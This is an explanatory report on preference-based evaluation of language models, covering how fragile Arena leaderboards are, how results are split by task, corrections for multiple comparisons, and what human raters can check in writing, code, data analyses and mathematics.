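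In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of another version of GPT-4. It had lost those two votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. An AI judge rated both votes as atypical of what users would prefer.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
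| Professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Upsets have so much influence because a vote moves a model's score in proportion to how surprising the outcome is. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss moves its score nine times as far as a win. Even so, removing two such losses from a model with 5,000 votes would add only about 0.3 points to its score, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost exactly level. With a gap of 0.3 points, voters would prefer the leader 50.04% of the time. That two votes can change which model is first is alarming for anyone who cares about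 first place, but it hardly affects the conclusion that the two models are equally popular.

Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that take confidence intervals into account, and found cases in which one model was the sole leader until they removed a small share of the votes. Confidence intervals allow for chance in which votes the site collects, but they do not show that a lead would remain if its most unusual votes were removed.

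The ranking from MT-bench, in which experts compared six models on 80 questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the voters were experts and the questions were carefully chosen. The number of models may matter as much, since a clear winner is more likely among six models than among dozens, where the top scores tend to be close. The basketball result supports this second explanation, because the data contain no careless voters and first place was still fragile.

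One remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to ask voters how confident they are and give confident votes more weight. Aczel and colleagues instead estimate each rater's reliability from the votes. In their model, a rater follows Bradley–Terry with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

chance that the rater picks A = q × λA ÷ (λA + λB) + (1 − q) ÷ 2

Random votes shrink rating gaps without favoring either model. If a fifth of all votes were coin flips, a true gap of 100 points would look like 79. Estimating each rater's reliability, q, can correct for this, but it requires many votes per person. The estimate also rises when a rater agrees with the statistical model's predictions, so someone with good judgment but unusual taste could look unreliable. Two of the study's three researchers worked at the time for Mabyduck, which sells rankings of this kind.

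### When one number per model is not enough

Bradley–Terry assumes that each model has one strength, which predicts its results against every opponent. But people could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry would then give all three models equal scores and wrongly predict an even split in every pair.

The formula also fails in the example with D, E and F, which contains no such cycle. When every pair counts equally, E leads D by 51 points. The formula therefore predicts that E will beat D 57% of the time, but E wins only 45% of the time. E ranks above D because its easy victories over F raised its score.

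Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, propose a method that does not assume that each model has a single strength. The evaluator first chooses what the score should measure, such as a model's average win rate against all the others (the Borda score). An AI judge or a model trained on earlier votes then predicts, for each prompt and each pair of models, how likely people are to prefer each answer.

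Averaging these predictions would give each model a score, but any bias in the predictions would also bias the score. The method therefore adds a correction based on how far the predictions differ from human votes. An evaluator can then combine many cheap AI predictions with fewer human votes and still get valid confidence intervals.

The correction works only if every pair of models has some chance of receiving votes, and if the missing votes would have resembled those cast for similar prompts and pairs. Public sites may not meet the second condition, since visitors who see little difference between two answers can leave without voting.

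Replacing Bradley–Terry with Borda scores never changes the order of the models when every pair has votes and counts equally. This is because the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give each model a predicted number of wins equal to its actual number, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The Borda score's advantage is that it doesn't predict the result of any individual pair. E's score of 67.5% is the average of its win rates of 45% against D and 90% against F.

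Rank centrality, another score that the new method can estimate, does change the order. It is based on a hypothetical reader who keeps switching between models and is more likely to switch to one that people prefer to the current model. Each model's score is the share of time the reader spends with it. In the example, D gets 40%, E 36% and F 24%, so D comes first, as its wins over both opponents might suggest.

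Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that no ranking method has every desirable property. E is the better choice for someone who wants the highest average win rate against the other models, and D for someone who wants a model that no other model beats. A company choosing between D and E needs neither ranking, because people prefer D in 55% of the direct votes between them.

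## How are results reported by task, and what can the breakdown hide?

A model's overall win rate is an average over whatever prompts people happened to submit. Someone who wants a model for one kind of work, such as debugging, needs to know its win rate on that kind, so many laboratories and voting sites split their results into task categories. The split's usefulness depends on who sorted the prompts, how they sorted them and how many votes each category received.

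### Who decides what counts as coding?

In a commissioned test, prompt writers usually know each prompt's category before they write it. Raters can also label prompts as they judge the answers, but they may disagree about whether repairing a spreadsheet formula is coding or analysis. Public sites receive far too many prompts for either method, so Arena uses language models to sort them.

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Categories* describes how battles are sorted into categories. A strong model labels a random sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles, and people may check its labels. The developers adjust a smaller, cheaper model until it mostly agrees with those labels, then use it to label the rest. While they were developing the creative writing category, the smaller model classified 96.1% of prompts correctly. It found 96.6% of the creative writing prompts, but only 66.7% of the prompts it put in the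 category belonged there.

These figures imply that about 75 of every 1,000 prompts were creative writing. The model labeled about 73 of them correctly and mislabeled about 36 other prompts as creative writing. Suppose a new version wins 40% of the time on the real creative writing prompts and 55% of the time on the mislabeled ones. Its reported win rate for the category would be about 45%, which is 5 points below even instead of 10.

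Categories also overlap. A message on Arena can have several tags or none, according to LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories*, and each category's ranking uses every conversation with that tag. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) gives the example of a request for five catchy brand names that combine Lego and résumé building, which is tagged as domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy, but not as creativity or creative writing. Because one request can count toward three categories, a model's lead in all three may reflect a single strength.

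The same label can mean different things in different reports. In a 2024 presentation, Chiang and colleagues put coding at 19% of Arena's votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by topic and put software development at about 30%, but their figure includes questions about AI, some of which involve no code. In Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, coding means building websites, and voters choose between the finished sites. Arena's mathematics tag also covers different kinds of prompts. Of the 8,035 prompts with that tag, Jung and colleagues counted only 2,773 with a definite, checkable answer.

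Difficulty varies within a category too. Scale Labs, which publishes analyses of Scale AI's voting data, found that 61.2% of the questions medical professionals asked in their own field were highly difficult, compared with 50.7% for legal professionals. Arena created a separate category for hard prompts by having Llama 3 70B check more than a million prompts against seven criteria. A smaller Llama 3 model did about as well as an older GPT-4 on English prompts but much worse on the hard ones.

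Another approach is to group prompts by which models do well on them. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026), in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering*, point out that "mathematics" covers both recalling a formula and working through a long derivation. Their method groups prompts by their wording and the results of a few comparisons between models. It improved ranking quality by an average of 17.64 percentage points over subject labels assigned by people. However, it had the large advantage of seeing the result of one comparison on each new prompt before ranking the models for it. Across three datasets, ranking quality rose 21–31% with that result and only 1–12% with the wording alone. The data were automated benchmark scores, so the method may work less well on human votes.

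### OpenAI's two tests against GPT-4o

The best-known breakdown by task comes from September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's trainers read anonymized answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to challenging, open-ended prompts and voted for the ones they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it in some language tasks. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model did not suit every use.

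OpenAI published the win rates only as a chart, so the text gives no number for "a large margin". The Indonesian edition, *Belajar untuk menalar dengan LLM* (2024), describes the chart as five bars with confidence intervals and a dashed reference line, but also gives no values. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter article, reports that the trainers preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing", but OpenAI's wording, that o1-preview was "not preferred", could also describe a tie.

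The Decoder reported that o1-preview ranked first in every area Arena evaluated, but those areas probably did not include writing. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, which announced the creative writing category, lists the earlier categories, such as coding, mathematics, hard prompts and instruction following, and none of them is specifically about writing. A model can therefore lead every category and still be weak at something Arena does not measure separately.

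For GPT-4.5, which does not reason at length before answering, OpenAI divided the prompts differently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports how often testers preferred it to GPT-4o in three groups of queries. The text of the announcement omits the groups' names, but DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5* matches them to the figures:

| Group | GPT-4.5's win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Creative | 56.8% |
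| Professional | 63.2% |
| Everyday | 57.0% |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, called the effects subtle and wanted to see the results with an "about the same" option. OpenAI doesn't report the number of votes, so it is unclear whether GPT-4.5's lead was really larger on professional queries than on everyday ones. The difference of 6.2 points would just reach statistical significance with about 480 votes in each group, but chance could easily explain it if each group had only 200.

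The tests compared o1-preview and GPT-4.5 separately with GPT-4o, but they don't show which of the two is better at coding. "Professional" queries could include code, data analysis and business letters, so a strong result on one could hide a weak result on another.

More recent reports do not share common categories. Microsoft AI sorted the prompts for its 2026 test of MAI-Thinking-1 into 15 kinds of task but broke down the raters' verdicts by qualities such as factuality and style. In Chinese writing, DeepSeek beat Gemini on everyday prompts and lost to Claude on the hardest ones, so readers can't tell whether it lost because of the harder prompts or the different opponent.

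### The same win rates, a different winner

The mix of prompts can decide which version wins overall. In this invented example, which leaves out ties, a new version is better than the old one at coding and mathematics, equal at analysis and worse at writing.

| Task | New version's win rate | Share of prompts, coding-heavy test | Share of prompts, writing-heavy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 40% | 10% |
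| Mathematics | 58% | 20% | 5% |
| Analysis | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Writing | 44% | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall win rate** | | **54.4%** | **47.8%** |

Each overall figure is the average of the task win rates, weighted by each task's share of the test. For the coding-heavy test, that is 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 58 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 44 = 54.4. The new version wins one test and loses the other, although its ability is the same in both. A company can do this calculation with its own mix of tasks. If it uses the model only for coding and writing, the new version wins overall when coding makes up more than 37.5% of requests.

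Jung and colleagues measured how much the mix of topics matters on Arena by ranking the models separately in each of 53 topics and comparing each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was above 0.93 for server administration and home maintenance, but 0.70 for front-end web development and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

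Some of the prompts in the mix hardly resemble work. More than 1,000 were only greetings, such as "hi there", and 205 asked how many r's are in "strawberry". Arena limits the influence of frequently repeated prompts in its rankings, but a user who wants a model for legal research may not want them to count at all. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose topics, weight each one and see the resulting ranking.

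Different task mixes can reverse the order of two versions that were tested separately. Suppose version X beats an older model 62% of the time in coding and 46% in writing, while version Y beats it 60% and 44% of the time. X has the higher win rate on both tasks. But if 30% of X's prompts and 70% of Y's were about coding, and the rest were about writing, X's overall win rate is 50.8% and Y's is 55.2%. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can mislead a reader who compares figures from separate tests, but it can't happen when the two versions answer the same prompts side by side.

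### Four small tests instead of one large one

Splitting the votes by task makes each result less precise. With 1,200 decisive votes and a close contest, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points. If the votes are divided equally among four tasks, each task has 300 votes and an interval of about ±5.7 points. The overall test can reliably detect a true win rate of 54%, but the test for a single task can reliably detect only a rate of about 58% or higher.

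Running more tests also raises the chance of a false finding. If two versions are equally popular in all four categories, each test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of showing a difference. Across four independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. The risk is usually somewhat lower when categories overlap, because they share votes.

Suppose the new version's true win rates also turned up exactly in a test with 300 votes on each task:

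| Task | Wins and losses | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 180 and 120 | 54.5% to 65.5% | 0.0005 |
| Mathematics | 174 and 126 | 52.4% to 63.6% | 0.006 |
| Analysis | 150 and 150 | 44.3% to 55.7% | 1 |
| Writing | 132 and 168 | 38.4% to 49.6% | 0.038 |

Three of the four results are significant when tested separately. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.0125, and the loss in writing is no longer significant. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 4, the next with 0.05 ÷ 3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The p-value for writing is the third smallest and is not below its threshold of 0.025, so the loss is not significant under this method either.

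The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among the announced results, instead of the chance of having any false findings. It therefore accepts more false findings in return for more true ones. Writing has the third-smallest p-value, which is just above the method's threshold of 0.0375 for that rank. Missing the threshold does not show that the new version is as good as the old one at writing. An evaluator who cares most about writing should name it as the main test before collecting votes, so that its result needs no correction.

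To show that a version is better at one task than at another, you have to test the difference between its two win rates. A significant win in one category and an insignificant one in another is not enough, since the two win rates could be almost the same. The gap between coding and writing is 16 points, with an interval of about ±8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Many published categories have far fewer than 300 votes. In Arena's 2024 analysis of Llama 3 70B, the model's highest win rate was in data processing, but Arena called the result inconclusive because the category had only 19 examples. A task that makes up 5% of Microsoft AI's 1,276 prompts has about 64 prompts, which gives an interval of roughly ±12 points. Even *DSArena*, which is devoted to data science, averages only 31 votes per pair of models, because its 2,038 votes are spread over 66 pairs.

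A large enough effect remains significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. In the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, a model called minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses. The difference between its mathematics results and its results elsewhere had a z above 8. The 53 models and 53 topics give 2,809 combinations, of which about 140 would look significant at the 5% level by chance, but even Bonferroni's correction requires a z of only 4.3. The model's results on narrower topics are less certain. If the search covered all 400 of the study's fine-grained topics, the threshold would be about 4.7, which its result in algebra (5.43) would pass but its result in advanced number theory (4.16) would not.

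### How sure is a model's rank in each category?

Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculated rank intervals for ten of the models in an Arena dataset of about 140,000 comparisons, leaving out ties. They gave each model a base score plus an adjustment for every tag on the prompt, then tested the gaps between models directly. Like Arena's rank spreads, the intervals run from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The table shows the estimated rank and its 95% interval for prompts with a single tag.

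| Model | Code | Math | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–7) | 6 (1–10) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (1–7) | 4 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 5 (1–8) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–7) | 2 (1–6) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (7–10) | 9 (6–10) |

Qwen-Max could rank anywhere from first to last in creative writing. The votes are much stronger evidence that Nova Pro is near the bottom than they are for any claim about which model is best at mathematics.

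Combining tags gave sharper results. On complex coding prompts, which had six tags, Qwen-Max ranked second and Grok-4 last. On creative prompts with four tags, Grok-4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ninth. Both of Grok-4's intervals contained only one rank. These estimates assume that a tag has the same effect whatever other tags accompany it, which may not be true. For example, difficulty might matter more in a coding request than in a poem.

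### Is a single ranking misleading?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that model rankings differ more by language than by task. They analyzed 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages and calculated separate Bradley–Terry rankings for each language, language family, task and combination of these. Rankings by language or language family predicted their own groups' votes much better than the global ranking did, but rankings by task alone were hardly better. Grok-4, in the global top five, ranked last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

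Some of the study's most striking figures are weaker evidence of differing tastes than they seem. It reports that 72% of decisive votes (nearly two-thirds in its summary) cancel out because each is offset by an opposite vote on the same two models. But if A beats B by 64 votes to 36, 72 of the 100 votes cancel, and voters with identical tastes would produce that result if the models were close in quality. Closeness would also explain why the global ranking gave the winner at least a 70% chance in only about one vote in ten, since the correct forecast for two equally popular models is 50%.

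Moondra and colleagues also write that the 50-point gap between first and 50th place on Arena means the leader would win only 53% of the time, but on Arena's base-10 scale that figure should be 57%.

The larger problem is that the study tested each ranking on the same votes used to calculate it. It allowed groups with as few as 50 votes, and ranking 52 models requires estimating 51 gaps, so in the smallest groups a ranking can fit random variation as easily as real preferences. Small groups also tend to exaggerate the gaps between models. However, the study found smaller gaps in random groups of votes than in language groups, which supports its conclusion if the random groups were equally small. A better test would be whether each ranking predicts votes that were not used to calculate it.

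Moondra and colleagues propose a small set of rankings instead of a single ranking. They count a vote as covered if at least one ranking in the set gave the actual winner a high enough probability. Five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. However, this measure picks the best-fitting ranking for each vote after the vote is known. A ranking and its exact reverse would together cover every vote between two models ranked far enough apart, but they wouldn't help anyone choose a model.

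Jung and colleagues found large changes between topics in the same Arena dataset, which seems to contradict the finding that tasks matter little. The results differ partly because Arena's ten task tags are broad and overlapping, while the 53 topics are narrower. The two studies also measured different things. When many models have nearly equal scores, a shift of a few points can move a model ten places in a ranking while barely changing how often people prefer it.

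## What can raters judge in writing, coding, analysis and mathematics?

A win rate shows which model people prefer for one kind of task, but how to interpret it depends on what they could check before voting. A rater can read all of two short stories in a few minutes, but can't audit two 13-page statistical reports in that time. Even an experienced programmer may not notice that a program fails until it runs.

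### Writing: experts and general readers pick different winners

A story has no correct answer, so the result is the readers' judgment, which depends on who the readers are. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared human and AI excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The human excerpts came from 28 writers trained mostly in leading American creative writing programs, and the AI excerpts came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the better piece of writing and the one closer to the author's style. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online.

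In one condition, the models received the same instructions as the writers. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on an author's complete works.

Share of choices that went to the AI text:

| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
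| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The prompted models lost badly among experts but won among general readers, so an evaluator's choice of readers would have determined the result. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do better with experts.

The paper gives the win rates in the last two rows but reports the first two only as odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger. It describes the experts' odds ratio of 0.13 for quality as a roughly eightfold preference for human writing. However, its method seems to count each comparison twice, once for each text, which squares the odds. For the fine-tuned model, it reports an odds ratio of 1.87 and a win rate of 58%, but a 58% win rate corresponds to odds of only 1.38. After correcting for the double counting, the experts preferred human writing by a little less than three to one.

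The companion study *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time, not 73%. The figure may be higher because the study counted the majority verdict on each pair. If three independent readers each choose the human text 73.5% of the time, their majority will choose it 82.7% of the time.

The companion study also asked readers to explain their choices in two to five sentences. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often wrote that a text was easier to follow. Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division when it grouped readers by the features of the stories they liked. One main type, made up largely of lay readers, favored accessible and varied language. Earlier studies of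 AI fiction may therefore have reached opposite conclusions partly because they recruited different readers.

Experts also agreed with each other far more than general readers did. On writing quality, kappa for the prompted models was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Two general readers therefore made the same choice only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Their overall preference for the AI text is still statistically significant.

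Agreement among experts does not prove that they were right. They had trained in similar programs and may have learned similar tastes. They may also have recognized the machine's style and voted partly on their opinion of AI. Detection software identified 97% of the prompted texts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose texts that the software flagged, while general readers did not avoid them. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the density of clichés explained about 16% of the experts' aversion, and experts could have disliked clichés regardless of who wrote the text.

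A reader can judge voice and sentences from a 450-word excerpt, but even an expert can't tell from it whether a plot holds together for 300 pages.

### Coding: a vote in seven seconds

Programmers often vote on code without running it. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected such votes from people at work. Its free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code shows two possible continuations of whatever the user is writing, stacked in random order. The user presses Tab to insert the upper one or Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, and the extension counts the choice as a vote. A user who likes neither keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

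These voters understand the task well because it is their own, and they have to work with the code they choose. But the median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared. In that time, programmers can see whether a few lines do roughly what they wanted, but they can't test the code, so they will discover any hidden bug only after voting.

The votes also come from a small share of the times people saw suggestions. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and users accepted fewer than one in 100. Users were less likely to vote when they had to wait, so Chi and colleagues showed faster pairs of models more often. The extension waited until both suggestions were ready before showing either, so that speed would not influence the choice.

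Preferences depended more on the type of task than on the programming language. Chi and colleagues compared each pair's win rate on website and server software tasks with its win rate on algorithm problems, which resemble coding competition exercises. The two rates differed by more than 16.6 percentage points in 14 of the 45 pairs of models. Only three pairs differed that much between Python and other languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on website and server tasks than on algorithm problems against four opponents, while Llama 3.1 405B did worse against four.

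Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Algorithm problems made up 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair if the votes were evenly spread. If the other group of tasks was equally small, chance alone would produce a difference of more than 16.6 points in about five pairs. The 14 observed differences are still more than chance would explain, but the contrast with programming languages is less certain because larger groups of votes would have produced fewer chance differences.

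### Running the code before voting

In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) let people run the code before they voted. A user asks two unnamed models for a program, and the site runs both results in a protected environment and shows them once both are ready. The user can then click through a website, play a game or edit the code. In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which 4,731 had a vote, at least two rounds of requests and code that had run.

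In one example, a user asked for a photo gallery website. Both programs looked reasonable as text, but when they ran, one produced an attractive grid of photos and the other fell short. Someone who had only read the code could easily have chosen the worse one.

The site did not compare these voters with a group who only read the code, so we don't know how many votes would have changed if they had not seen the output. For indirect evidence, Zhuo and colleagues had 15 AI judges predict the human votes, first from the code alone and then with screenshots and other output. Thirteen became more accurate with the output. GPT-4o improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, where guessing among the three options (A, B or a tie) would give about 33%. The largest gains were in drawing diagrams and making games. Two judges became less accurate, one by more than ten points, so some models may handle images badly. The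 improvement in the other 13 suggests that people based their votes on behavior that is hard to predict from the code.

Running a program shows a rater only how it handles the inputs they try. A login page can work in a demonstration and still store passwords insecurely. Raters' votes are better evidence when they have run the code than when they have only read it, but they don't replace automated tests or a security review.

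### What is left to prefer when both programs work?

When two programs pass the same tests, people can still disagree about which is better to work with. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) gave three developers 100 pairs of unlabeled code changes. Both changes in each pair repaired the same program and passed every available test. The developers chose the one that was easier to review and understand. Automatic measures of this quality can contradict each other. In one pair, a measure that counts edits favored a short repair by o4-mini, while a measure that compares the wording and structure of the code favored a longer rewrite by GPT-4.1.

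Programmers also differ in taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, identified four qualities on which reasonable programmers disagree: complexity, comments, readability and how far to divide code into separate parts. They collected 73 experts' preferences on about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets. They also tested 13 language models, which often preferred one approach when given a description and the opposite when shown the code. People may be inconsistent in the same way, which would be a reason to show raters code instead of asking what they like.

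Raters' preferences for code depend on correctness and other qualities. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that a score combining test results with how well the model followed instructions about the code predicted human preference substantially better than either part alone. A company can rely mainly on tests if it only needs working code, but if its staff must maintain the code for years, it also has reason to ask programmers which model version they prefer.

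### Analysis: two long reports and one vote

A data analysis contains code, statistics, charts and prose, so a rater has much more to check. *DSArena*, published in November 2026, collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models over four months. A user uploads data, asks a question and picks one model, and the site picks another. Both models analyze the data with the same tools, and the site shows the two analyses in random order for a blind vote.

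The average analysis took 12 minutes and produced ten figures, and the average report had 13 pages and about 3,200 words. Reading the text of two such reports takes nearly half an hour at an ordinary speed. Checking the statistics could take much longer, since the user might have to inspect the code and repeat parts of the analysis. A user who turned to an AI model to avoid that work is unlikely to check both reports before voting.

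Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 1858 points, 133 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence interval for this lead is 73 to 196 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On the site's scale, which is the same as Arena's, users should prefer Opus 5 to Sol in about 68% of direct comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 1164 points and won only 43 of its 297 comparisons. Its low reasoning setting may partly explain this result. The four GPT-5.6 and Claude models with a stated setting ran at a high one.

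#### More figures, more tables, longer runs

*DSArena* also measured which features of an analysis were associated with winning. The middle column of the table shows how often the analysis with more of each feature won. The last column gives an odds ratio, controlling for the two models and the other measured features. A ratio above 1 means that more of the feature was associated with more wins.

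| Feature | Win rate of the analysis with more | Odds ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 69.3% | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
| Words | 68.3% | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| Files produced | 67.2% | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
| Uses of software tools | 64.1% | 1.08 (0.74–1.55) |
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| Pages | 50.4% | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |

When two analyses are otherwise evenly matched, the one with more figures should win about 63% of the time if the gap is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two reports. Reports with more words usually won too, but apparently because they had more tables and figures or came from longer runs. Word count had no clear link with winning once the calculation accounted for the other features.

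These associations don't show that adding a chart wins votes. A model that explores the data thoroughly may run longer, draw more charts and reach better conclusions, and users may be rewarding the conclusions. The result for running time may also be too favorable to slow models, because the votes on long runs come partly from people who were willing to wait. Users could stop an analysis if the other had already finished, and four in five users who did this stopped it within ten minutes.

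Users could also give one or more reasons for their vote. Of the 1,751 votes with a reason, 61% cited completeness, 49% accuracy and 32% better charts. Completeness is relatively easy to judge because users can notice a missing section or an unanswered question without repeating any calculations. Accuracy is much harder to judge, and a user who ticks "More accurate" may mean only that the report seemed careful. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rating among votes that cited accuracy, while Opus 5 led among those that cited completeness or charts. This suggests that users saw different strengths in the two models, but it doesn't establish that Sol made fewer errors.

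#### People and AI judges on the same 500 pairs

Three AI judges read 500 of the pairs under the same blind conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the human vote 66.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6%. These rates are slightly below those for human experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, who agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. *DSArena* has only one human vote per pair, so it can't measure agreement between its own users.

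The judges and the users differed consistently in what they preferred. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges, and the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6%. The judges were more likely than users to favor the analysis that involved more tools and produced more files, and in their explanations they put more emphasis on validation and on whether the statistics supported the conclusions.

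Gaps this large may not hold across the whole site. In the full set of votes, the report with more figures won only 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages only 50.4%. A random sample of 500 would almost never differ this much from the full set, so these pairs were probably unusual.

The most direct evidence on presentation and correctness comes from 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users picked the more correct report in 15 of the 37 pairs (40.5%), while the three judges picked it in 78.4%, 67.6% and 78.4%. In one pair, both reports were survival analyses, which study how long it takes for an event to happen. The user preferred the report by Claude Opus 4.6, which had better charts, while all three judges preferred the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of the judges explained that GPT-5.6 Terra's report dealt properly with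 cases in which the event had not yet happened and did not treat a statistically insignificant result as proof that two groups were the same.

This result is weaker than it first appears. With 37 pairs, the interval for the users' rate runs from about 26% to 57%, so users may have been as likely to choose the more correct report as the other. The judges also decided which report was more correct, so their tendency to choose it is unsurprising, and an independent statistician might have disagreed with them about which one it was. Still, nothing in the 37 pairs suggests that users noticed the statistical problems, so a company that bases decisions on such reports should have someone check the methods separately.

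### Mathematics: when the wrong answer wins

Many mathematics questions have one correct answer, so evaluators can compare votes with the correctness of the responses. Jung and colleagues did this for Arena. They took the 2,773 mathematics prompts with a definite answer, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade both responses to each, and kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two models' grades agreed.

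| Responses | Share of prompts | How people voted |
|---|---|---|
| One correct, one incorrect | 23% | Chose the correct response 74% of the time |
| Both correct | 67% | Still picked a winner 56% of the time |

When only one response was correct, 26% of the votes did not go to it, though some of these may have been ties rather than votes for the wrong response. Voters often made errors on prompts with complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. They could have found the mistakes with a calculator. The AI graders disagreed about which responses were correct on the 630 prompts that the study excluded, so voters may have done worse there.

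The 74% shows how much noise a preference test adds when the aim is to measure accuracy. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on every prompt in a test. If all the votes are decisive, the model that is always right gets a win rate of 74%, while it would score 100% against an answer key. The study did not vary the presentation while keeping the mathematics the same, so the 74% does not show that people prefer incorrect answers when they are well presented.

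Both responses were correct on two-thirds of the prompts, so most votes concerned something other than correctness. GPT-5.2 labeled the styles of explanation in these pairs. Half of the winning responses were concise, 48% elaborated beyond the minimum and 39% had a clear structure such as steps or a table. Concise and elaborate responses won about equally often, so no single style suits everyone. A student may want every step of a derivation that an engineer would skip. The vote records which explanation one person preferred, but usually not whether that person was a student or an engineer.

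#### After a computer has checked the proof

A program called a proof checker can verify a proof written in a formal language, so people don't need to vote on whether each step follows. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because raters' preferences can't establish that. Raters can then judge whether the proof helps anyone understand the result.

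Computer-checked proofs written by AI can be hard to learn from. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the possible logical compression formal proofs achieve. Logical compression is, broadly, the saving from proving an intermediate result once and then reusing it. AI-written proofs achieved 31%, compared with 73% in mathlib, a large library that mathematicians have built. Among proofs that used no automated tools, the figures were 55% for AI and 86% for mathlib.

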